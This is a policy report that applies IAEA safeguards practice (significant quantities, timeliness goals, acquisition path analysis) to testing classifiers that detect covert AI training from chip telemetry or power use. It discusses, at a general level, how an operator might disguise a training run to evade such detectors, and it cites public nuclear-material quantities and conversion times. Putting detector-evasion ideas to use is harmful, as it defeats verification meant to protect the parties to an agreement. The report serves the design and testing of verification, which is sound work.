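# Acquisition path analysis and detection-probability goals in IAEA safeguards as models for testing AI workload classifiers

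## Nuclear safeguards and compute workload classifiers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that checks whether states keep their promise not to turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its technical measures for doing this, called safeguards, are material accounts, inspections, seals, cameras and laboratory samples. A compute workload classifier, a much newer tool, is a program that infers from measurements of computing hardware whether the hardware is training an AI model, running one or doing something else. Both serve verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes in general terms as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. In both cases, the inspected party may want to hide something and chooses how to hide it.

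### What a state accepts under a comprehensive safeguards agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in March 1970. All parties except the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the treaty promise not to make or acquire nuclear explosives and to accept IAEA safeguards. A comprehensive safeguards agreement puts the second promise into effect. It covers all source and special fissionable material (broadly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Its only purpose is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives.

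The state must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA in an initial report, keep accounts of later changes and supply design information about its facilities. It must also admit inspectors, whose access on routine inspections is limited to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, though it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. If the state's information is not enough for the IAEA to do its job, the IAEA can seek a special inspection with wider access, after consulting the state.

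The Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. A state can own tonnes of uranium and run reactors that produce plutonium as a by-product while complying fully. Inspectors therefore learn little from the presence of such material. They have to find out whether it is where the state declared it to be, and whether the state has more that it did not declare.

In every state with a comprehensive agreement the IAEA pursues the same generic objectives:

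- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared sites, such as the removal of spent reactor fuel from storage;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites, for instance the irradiation of undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole, which would include a secret enrichment plant.

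Until the 1990s, most safeguards effort went into declared sites. That changed after undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen its checks on whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for further agreements that give inspectors more information and access to more places.

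The IAEA aims to provide credible assurance rather than certainty, and to deter states through the risk of early detection. According to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the agency first analyses the plausible paths by which a state could acquire weapon-usable material, then sets technical objectives for the steps along them, and only then picks safeguards measures. In the first stage, acquisition path analysis, the agency does not judge whether the state intends to take any of these paths.

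### Training, inference and why an agreement might separate them

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), adjusts the weights, and repeats the cycle many times. Inference, the use of a trained model, requires only forward passes and does not change the weights. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that training is hard to disguise partly because the hardware has to do this extra arithmetic.

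The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, in the number format that computers use for fractions. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak rate of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, as 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format. Ten thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach the threshold at their peak rate, and longer in practice because real runs fall short of the peak.

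A threshold of this kind usually triggers a duty to register, report or undergo an audit. Some proposals are stricter. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 plan by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would monitor, restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds but allow inference. Large training runs produce new and more capable models, while inference is how people use existing models. Limiting only training would therefore slow the arrival of new capabilities without shutting down working services, provided that inspectors can tell the two activities apart on the same chips.

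*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distinction between training and inference is too coarse to verify most of the rules it studies. One reason is that developers train models on text that other models have generated, and generating that text is inference. A state could therefore keep within a narrow definition of training and still do much of the work of developing a model. But the paper finds classification useful for more modest rules. It argues that, to confirm that an actor has refrained from certain kinds of AI development, it can be enough to establish how much computing went into development and how much went elsewhere, and then to examine only the development share.

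### What a workload classifier measures and reports

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power could verify both the stage of an AI model's life to which a customer's work belongs, such as large-scale training or inference ("workload classification"), and how much computing the work used ("compute accounting"). A method that succeeds at one may not succeed at the other. For example, power measurements can reveal a training-like pattern but, as Kimpson and colleagues found in their study of covert compute, place only a weak limit on the amount of hidden work.

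Rahman and Tajdari classify workloads using nine hardware readings that NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) already provide. The readings, taken once a second, cover how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic into and out of the chip. None of them exposes the code, the weights or the training data, which matters to companies and states that want to keep these secret. But the operator controls the hardware that produces the readings, so the method needs a safeguard against false ones.

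External sensors avoid that dependence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a verifier's current probe on the auxiliary power supply of a single GPU and left the operator in full control of the chip. They recorded 1,610 traces, 680 of them adversarial, across seventeen AI models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a meter on the whole facility instead, though so far only in simulation. In a large training run, many chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second and produces a rhythm in the facility's electricity use. Inference servers add and drop requests at every step, so their power fluctuates without a steady rhythm. The detector searches the power trace for a rhythm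 that persists, even if its frequency drifts.

The later stages are similar for all sensors. Software cuts the recording into windows lasting seconds or minutes, condenses each window into a few features or a spectrum, and calculates a score. Rahman and Tajdari's score is the probability that the GPU is training, as estimated by 400 decision trees. The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which is set as a matter of policy. A regulator looking for covert training would set it low and tolerate more false alarms, while a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers would set it higher.

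The meaning of an alarm depends on the detector's design. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fits a model only to recordings of the operator's declared work. The detector raises an alarm at anything sufficiently unlike that work, so an undeclared physics simulation would set it off as readily as undeclared training. Any load with a training-like cycle, including some legitimate inference, can trigger the facility-meter detector. An alarm from either detector therefore does not prove that someone trained a model.

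### Two ways to be wrong

There are four possible outcomes at any moment, because the operator is either complying with the agreement or violating it, and the classifier either raises an alarm or does not.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance** | False alarm, probability α | Correct silence, probability 1 − α |
| **Violation** | Detection, probability 1 − β | Missed violation, probability β |

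The false-alarm probability α is the chance of an alarm given that the operator is complying. The non-detection probability β is the chance of no alarm given a violation, and the detection probability is 1 − β. Each row adds up to one, but the rows are separate: α says nothing about what happens during a violation. The IAEA uses the same two symbols in its statistical tests of nuclear material accounts, where it generally keeps α small, for example at 1%, to limit the number of false leads that inspectors must pursue. (In the study of covert compute, β has an unrelated meaning, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot exclude.)

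For a given detector and set of measurements, raising the threshold lowers α and raises β. Both figures must also be stated for a particular unit of observation. Kimpson and colleagues score the facility's power in five-minute windows, mostly with α at 1%. A day contains 288 such windows, so if every window that crossed the threshold counted as an alarm, a compliant facility would produce about three false alarms a day. To judge a whole run, they combine the windows in a further test with a much lower false-alarm rate.

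The difference in how α and β are estimated matters more than the trade-off between them. To estimate α, a tester needs recordings of compliant work. Kimpson and colleagues simulate many traces of a facility doing what it declared and set the threshold so that only a fraction α of the traces exceed it. No comparable set of recordings determines β, because there is no standard violation. Each way of hiding a training run has its own non-detection probability, β(v) for a violation v. A published detection rate is an average of 1 − β(v) over whichever violations the testers included.

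Suppose a test collection holds 1,000 training runs, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 use the same disguise. A classifier that correctly labels every ordinary run and misses every disguised one scores 98%, yet a cheater who knows about the disguise escapes every time. Adding another 10,000 ordinary runs would push the score towards 100% without making the cheater any easier to catch. The inspector therefore needs to know the largest probability of a miss, β(v), among the violations that are practical for the cheater. Practicality matters because many disguises slow training down or make it less efficient.

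Kimpson and colleagues separate three kinds of operator in their experiment. A compliant operator runs only the declared inference, a benign one trains without caring whether the meter reveals it, and a concealing one knows the detector and changes its workload to evade it. A classifier needs high accuracy on the first two to be useful, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform on the third. Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2% accuracy over their whole collection, but 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

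Few diversions are known, and a state planning a new one would choose its method with the inspections in mind, so nuclear inspectors could not have solved this problem by collecting more examples. Safeguards planners therefore consider what a state could do before they consider what a given measurement would detect. Classifier testers can work in the same order, first listing the ways to carry out and conceal a forbidden training run and then choosing the test workloads.

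### Earlier comparisons with the IAEA

Writers on AI governance have looked to the IAEA for several years, mostly for its institutions. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described how the IAEA came to plan safeguards for each state as a whole, and how it handles odd findings, normally by first asking the state for clarification. He also noted that the IAEA supplements on-site inspections with video cameras and machines that automatically count and measure nuclear material.

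*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the IAEA's combination of inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples, satellite images and material accounts as a "vital role model", and cites its part in exposing undeclared nuclear work in Iran. This supports using many sources of evidence with political backing, but it gives little help in deciding whether a single instrument is good enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also refers often to the IAEA, but warns that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A classifier could in principle fill that gap.

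Baker, Kulp and colleagues based their framework on the IAEA's division between correct and complete declarations. In it, a verifier must confirm that declared uses of AI chips are as described and that no undeclared uses exist. They assessed each verification method partly by its probability of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government, and by how often it would raise false alarms. They also considered how a state might circumvent each method. This resembles safeguards planning, although they started from the methods, whereas the IAEA starts from the paths a state could take to acquire a weapon.

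Kimpson's study of GPU current has the closest link between nuclear safeguards and workload detection. He compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which is a reason to investigate and may have an innocent explanation. He also uses the operator's declaration as the baseline, much as nuclear inspectors check material against the state's accounts. He does not derive the study's evasion strategies from an analysis of the routes open to a violator, and he did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

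As of December 2026, three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web had found no work that applies acquisition path analysis to workload classifiers. Those searches did not cover safeguards journals or conference proceedings, where an earlier attempt may exist. The path analysis is established IAEA practice, and the detection rates come from published AI experiments. The combination is new, and none of the work found in those searches reports testing it on a real classifier.

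## Deciding how large a violation must be caught, and how soon

To judge whether a measurement is good enough, inspectors need to know how small a diversion it must reveal, and how soon. The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, from the early 1970s, sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it does not define "timely" in days or "significant" in kilograms.

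The IAEA gave the problem to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. In 1977, after several years of work, the group proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group presented these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. In an account of its safeguards from the early 1980s, the IAEA conceded that physics and engineering alone could not determine the values, and that the choice also involved policy.

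### Significant quantities and conversion times

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make an explosive device. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235 by weight. Low enriched uranium contains less than 20% and needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon, so its significant quantity is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium.

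The 8 kg and 25 kg figures come from a 1967 United Nations report, which estimated how much material a single device requires. They include metal unavoidably lost in manufacturing, so they are larger than the critical mass, the minimum for an explosive chain reaction.

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. Estimates of conversion time assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

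| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

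The goals in the last column come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. They govern how often inspectors check that nobody has removed a significant quantity in a single action. The glossary defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and the IAEA wanted it to correspond approximately to the conversion time. Two decades earlier, the IAEA had interpreted "approximately" as a factor of one to three and used a goal of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The later goal of one month is three to four times the conversion time of metal.

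Much of the gap exists because taking inventory interrupts production. To take a complete inventory of a plant that handles plutonium as powder or solution, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert what is left into a form that can be measured accurately. That often takes longer than seven to ten days, and the IAEA pointed out that a plant that had to do it every seven to ten days would produce nothing. It put the practical limit at four inventories a year, and most operators would resist more than one or two. Inspectors compensate with cameras, seals, frequent partial inventories and, at some larger plants, a continuous presence.

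The IAEA also distinguished between the amount it wanted to detect and the amount it could commit to detecting at a particular plant. At a research reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies and aim to notice if one is missing. An assembly usually contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, far below a significant quantity. At a large plant that processes loose material, measurement uncertainty was then about 1% of everything measured, which could exceed a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore set an inspection goal of up to five significant quantities for a few plants handling low enriched uranium. It did not change the definition of a significant quantity, and it acknowledged that it might miss a smaller diversion at those plants.

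### Where the timeliness goals stand now

The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the significant quantities and conversion times from the 2001 edition but no longer has a separate entry for the three timeliness goals. Its explanation of inspection frequency still refers to "timeliness detection goals", and the IAEA still defines a timeliness component for inspections under its Safeguards Criteria, the standard schedule of checks for each type of facility that it drew up between 1988 and 1995.

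The definition of detection time has changed more. It is now an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the path. The old goals treated all states as equally prepared because, as IAEA (2014) explained to its governing board, they were based on the assumption that no state's ability to process diverted material could be ruled out. The new definition lets planners consider what a particular state would still have to do. A state that has no means of separating plutonium from spent fuel has a longer path than one with a working plant, so inspectors have more time to detect the diversion.

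The IAEA uses both the old and new approaches. It relies mainly on the Safeguards Criteria for states where it has not yet written a state-specific approach. In 2014 it also planned to keep basing its work at declared sites mainly on Criteria-based checks in states for which it had not concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The 2001 glossary already permitted longer timeliness goals for states for which it had drawn that conclusion.

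Outsiders can no longer easily tell how well the IAEA meets its goals. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017) reported that the guidelines for states with the favourable conclusion still required minimum quantity and timeliness goals, but that the IAEA's annual implementation report had stopped giving the results. The approaches for individual states are internal documents. It would therefore be wrong to describe "one month, three months, one year" either as the rule the IAEA applies everywhere today or as obsolete.

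### Cochran's objections

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, thought both sets of numbers were too lenient. He argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were technically indefensible and that the IAEA should cut them to about an eighth, or 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235.

His own table of weapon requirements shows that this depends on the designer's skill and the size of the explosion. For a one-kiloton explosion, a designer with high technical capability needs about 1 kg of plutonium, and one with low capability about 3 kg. For twenty kilotons, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb, the figures are 3 kg and 6 kg. The factor of eight thus applies to a very skilled designer who accepts a small explosion. A designer with low capability who wants a Hiroshima-sized explosion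 needs 6 kg plus manufacturing losses, which is not far from the IAEA's 8 kg.

The IAEA had anticipated the point about skill. It accepted that the sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce the amount of material needed, but treated these as special cases it need not consider. It also noted that safeguards with a goal of a given size can still detect smaller diversions, though with lower probability. Both arguments are reasonable for a state building its first weapon on its own. They are weaker if the state can buy or steal a good design, and Cochran was writing shortly after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

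Cochran agreed with the IAEA's estimate that converting metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days. By his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. He could not see why the goal for detecting a diversion should then be a month. A state could divert the metal just after an inspection and have finished components weeks before the next one.

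Besides citing the disruption to plants, the IAEA answered that a state had little to gain from a sudden diversion, because it would know that the next inventory would expose it and it could instead legally withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. This argument about motive is less reassuring when a state needs only a few weeks' head start.

Cochran's broader objection was that even a goal of seven to ten days would fail, because the IAEA's staff would need longer than that to report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to report to the UN Security Council, before any diplomatic pressure could begin. He concluded that no inspection schedule could provide timely warning for this material, and that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of it. The argument applies wherever the forbidden step takes less time than the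 response to an alarm.

### A reference violation for AI training

AI law has no accepted counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. Anyone who tests a workload classifier needs one, because without it a developer can report success on training runs too large for any cheater to attempt. This report uses "reference violation" to mean the smallest covert training run that a test suite must show the classifier can catch. The term is new and does not come from IAEA practice or any AI agreement. A usable definition must state how much computing the run involves, what the cheater starts with, how many chips take part, and the latest moment at which an alarm would still help.

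The amount of computing that a classifier must detect should come from the agreement it is meant to enforce, and existing thresholds differ widely. The draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings extra duties but no ban. The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A classifier that reliably catches runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could be adequate for enforcing the American threshold but nearly useless for the draft agreement, whose limit is a hundred times lower.

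The starting point matters for the same reason that the IAEA assigns different conversion times to different materials. Cochran calculated that producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes 5,422 of the industry's standard units of enrichment work. Starting from fresh reactor fuel already enriched to 4%, and leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, takes 894 units, a reduction of more than 80%. A developer who further trains a finished model is in a similar position, since someone else has already done most of the computing. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, ten times lower, for further training of an existing model. A test suite likewise needs one reference violation for training from scratch and a smaller one for further training.

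Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early attempt to work out how many AI chips inspectors must sample to catch a violation that uses a given amount of computing within a given period. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with roughly 6×10²³ FLOP. Shavit proposed that firmware on each chip should occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to prove that each record came from a permitted training run.

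If a fraction *f* of the chips hold evidence of the forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one that holds evidence is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With evidence on 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance. If the cheater does the same amount of computing on a tenth as many chips, the run takes longer. Inspectors then need about ten times the sample for the same chance, but they also have longer to collect it.

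Shavit's scheme depends on chips with special firmware. The newer telemetry and power-meter classifiers don't need this firmware and are easier to introduce, but they provide weaker evidence than a saved copy of the weights. They also lack an agreed quantity and deadline for detection of the kind Shavit tried to set.

### From a number of operations to a number of days

A run's duration is its total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip completes per second. A reasonable assumption for an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, is 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is about 40% of its peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, because the chip spends the rest of its time waiting for data and for other chips. Ten thousand H100s complete 4×10¹⁸ useful operations per second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes them 29 days.

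| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

These figures serve the same purpose as conversion times in safeguards, and faster chips shorten them all. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the 29 days fall to less than 12.

If the run in the middle row used 1,000 chips, inspectors who visit every three months would have three opportunities to find it before it ended. With 10,000 chips, monthly visits could miss it altogether. With 100,000, only continuous monitoring could catch it, and somebody would have to be ready to act on an alarm within hours.

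An alarm must come early enough to leave time for a response. If inspectors need a week to investigate an alarm and get the chips stopped, the alarm for a run on 10,000 chips must come by day 22, when the run has reached about 7.6×10²⁴ FLOP. On 100,000 chips, the whole run takes less than half a week, so inspectors could not stop it in time. A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, which Cochran also found with plutonium metal. The remedies are similar to those for plutonium. The parties could limit how many chips anyone may connect together without permanent inspectors, or agree in advance that certain alarms stop the chips automatically.

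The AI deadline is stricter than the nuclear one in one respect. Half-finished weapon components don't work as a weapon, but developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and a model three-quarters of the way through its run may be nearly as capable as the finished one. Stopping the chips does not recover a copy that has already been moved off-site. The end of the run is therefore the latest possible deadline for detection, and a cautious agreement would set it much earlier.

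A longer run gives the classifier more data. With the five-minute windows that Kimpson and colleagues use, a 3-day run contains about 830 windows, a 29-day run about 8,300 and a 289-day run about 83,000. But in a facility of 100,000 chips, the slowest run uses only 1% of them, so its signal in the facility's electricity use is faint. The fastest run uses every chip, so no lawful work hides it, but the classifier has little time to detect it. Success against one is little evidence of success against the other. A single reference quantity therefore produces several test cases, much as 8 kg of plutonium has different detection deadlines as metal and in spent fuel.

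If no available sensor can detect the reference violation in time, the tester can follow the precedent of the IAEA's handling of large uranium plants. The tester can leave the reference violation at 10²⁵ FLOP, report that the equipment at this site reliably detects only runs of at least, say, 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and let the parties decide how to cover the gap. Raising the reference violation to match the equipment would hide the gap in the results.

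### How well FLOP holds up as a unit

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on nuclear physics, which does not change, and on the designer's skill, which changes the amount by a factor of two or three in Cochran's estimates. The IAEA could therefore keep its 8 kg figure for almost half a century, with critics mainly disputing where in that range it should have been set originally.

Computing is different, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls tenfold in 27 months. A model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would then take 10²⁴, and 10,000 chips could train it in 3 days instead of 29. A test suite built around the original run would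 no longer cover the smallest runs that pose the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

Recent figures suggest that the pace of progress has increased. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text (here, the company's own code). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the resources put into training, would suggest a slowdown. Some of the improvement may come from larger runs, so the comparison does not give a new halving time. Even so, it makes it risky to fix a FLOP limit for several years on the assumption that progress will continue at its earlier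 rate.

One response is to limit capability directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

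Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually followed, the loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*ᵢ, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text and the evaluators allow for differences in how the models divide it into tokens.

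Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That shift would complicate verification because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and because it includes long periods of generating attempts at a task, which the hardware runs as inference.

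A more basic obstacle for a workload classifier is that measuring perplexity requires running the model on a chosen text. The classifier has only measurements of electrical current or processor activity, and a state that trains a model in secret will not hand it over for evaluation. A perplexity limit can work between companies that submit their models for testing, but it cannot define what should trigger an alarm on a power meter. A limit in FLOP can at least be converted into chips and days.

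An agreement could still use both units. The parties could set their limit as a level of capability, measured by perplexity or by a metric that avoids Kaplan's objections. Once or twice a year, a technical body would estimate how many operations the best available methods need to reach that level, and testers would update the reference violation and its deadlines. A classifier that passed in January might then fail in July even if its software hadn't changed. A certificate should therefore state which reference violation was used in the test and the date of the estimate used to set it.

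Such a body would have to choose, as the IAEA's advisory group did, whether to assume an ordinary violator or an exceptionally skilled one. The IAEA set aside the most sophisticated weapon designs because the states that had mastered them already had nuclear weapons and were not the ones it had to watch. With AI, the parties most able to break a limit on training also have the most efficient methods, some of them unpublished. An estimate based on published methods would set the reference violation too high for those parties, so it is safer to base the estimate on the least computing that a leading developer might plausibly need.

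## Listing the routes a cheating state could take

A reference quantity and a deadline set how large a violation inspectors must catch and how quickly, but not where they should look. To decide where to look, the IAEA uses acquisition path analysis, which lists the routes open to the state. The method grew out of reforms made after inspections in Iraq failed to cover a whole class of routes.

### Iraq and the routes nobody inspected

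Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and placed its declared nuclear facilities under safeguards. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. They mainly checked two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store, which together covered little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information.

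The IAEA says its inspectors discovered an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, soon after the Gulf War. That July, Iraq declared that it had worked on several methods of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges, but it still called the work peaceful. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq denied any weapons work until mid-October, when it acknowledged weapons research at Tuwaitha.

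Even perfect checks of the declared reactors and fuel would not have revealed an enrichment programme in other buildings. A year later, the IAEA also had difficulty verifying North Korea's first report of its nuclear material. PNNL, an American government laboratory, writes that the two cases helped convince people that the IAEA could not detect undeclared activities with the reports and access it then had.

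The 1993 reforms, called Programme 93+2, separated measures that the IAEA could take under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. The second group led to the Model Additional Protocol. In Iraq's case, a list of routes would have shown planners that they were watching only declared sites, and that finding no violations there was no evidence about secret plants. The list alone would not have exposed Iraq's programme, because inspectors would still have lacked the necessary information and access.

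### How the IAEA draws up its list

The IAEA's glossary gives an example of a route with three steps. The state first diverts spent reactor fuel that it has declared. It then reprocesses the fuel (dissolves it and separates out the plutonium) at a declared plant, without declaring the work. Finally, it converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location. Inspectors have three chances to detect this route because each step leaves different evidence: missing fuel, unexplained activity at a known plant, and signs of an unknown plant.

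A team at the IAEA called a state evaluation group carries out the analysis for each state. Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, give the four stages in the agency's internal guide:

1. Gather information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear facilities and capabilities.
2. Identify the technically plausible routes and draw them.
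3. Assess the state's technical ability to carry out each step, and the actions it might take.
4. Estimate how long each route would take.

*The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, reports that the IAEA considers a route plausible if the state could use it to acquire at least one significant quantity within five years. A route that is feasible in principle fails this test if the state would need too long to build the plants.

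Renda and colleagues consider the time estimate the hardest part of the analysis. It requires comparing the difficulty of each process with the particular state's skills. For diversion, the state's verified declarations supply most of the facts. For secret plants, analysts depend more on scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, which are less reliable. A small reprocessing plant may be very hard to spot before it starts up, and a state can spread its purchases across several suppliers or restrict what its scientists publish.

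The IAEA uses a reference work called the physical model to keep different teams consistent. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) describes it as an encyclopaedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel and separated plutonium. Experts first drafted it in the late 1990s as part of Programme 93+2. Each volume covers one step, such as enrichment, and its chapters cover the ways of doing it. For every process, the model lists indicators, which are the equipment, materials and techniques that might reveal it.

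Each indicator in the model is rated strong, medium or weak. Renda and colleagues define a strong indicator as both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one as necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one as neither. Reed and Feldman describe the rating more simply, as a measure of how specific the indicator is to one step, and they want the model to record separately whether the step requires it. A builder can make gas centrifuge rotors from a special steel or from carbon fibre, for example, so the absence of one of these materials proves little.

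They also think the model concentrates too much on operating industrial plants. A filament winding machine, which can make carbon-fibre rotors, points to centrifuge enrichment, but it would be in a workshop, not in the enrichment plant itself. Inspectors who know only what a running plant looks like could miss the years of preparation before it.

### Turning the list into a graph

Researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, worked with outside specialists to develop a version of the method that a computer can carry out. In the account by Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, the options open to a state form a graph. Its nodes are forms of nuclear material, such as spent fuel, and its edges are the processes by which the state gets from one node to another. There are four types of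 edge:

- **Diversion:** the state takes declared material from an existing facility.
- **Misuse:** the state produces or processes undeclared material in a declared facility.
- **Undeclared import:** the state obtains material from abroad without reporting it.
- **Clandestine processing:** the state produces or processes material in a secret facility.

The IAEA guidance that Renda and colleagues cite adds a fifth type, domestic production of uranium or thorium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards procedures to apply.

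Analysts start with a general graph based on the physical model and remove the edges that a particular state cannot use. For example, if a state has no declared enrichment plant, they remove the edge for misusing one. They keep the edge for clandestine enrichment for every state, because the lack of a declared plant is not evidence against a secret one.

A simplified graph for plutonium shows how this works. "Origin" is the starting node, before the state has any material for a weapon.

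| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Spent fuel | Diversion; misuse of a declared reactor; undeclared import; clandestine reactor |
| Origin | Separated plutonium | Diversion; undeclared import |
| Origin | Plutonium metal | Diversion; undeclared import |
| Spent fuel | Separated plutonium | Misuse of a declared plant; clandestine plant |
| Separated plutonium | Plutonium metal | Misuse of a declared plant; clandestine plant |

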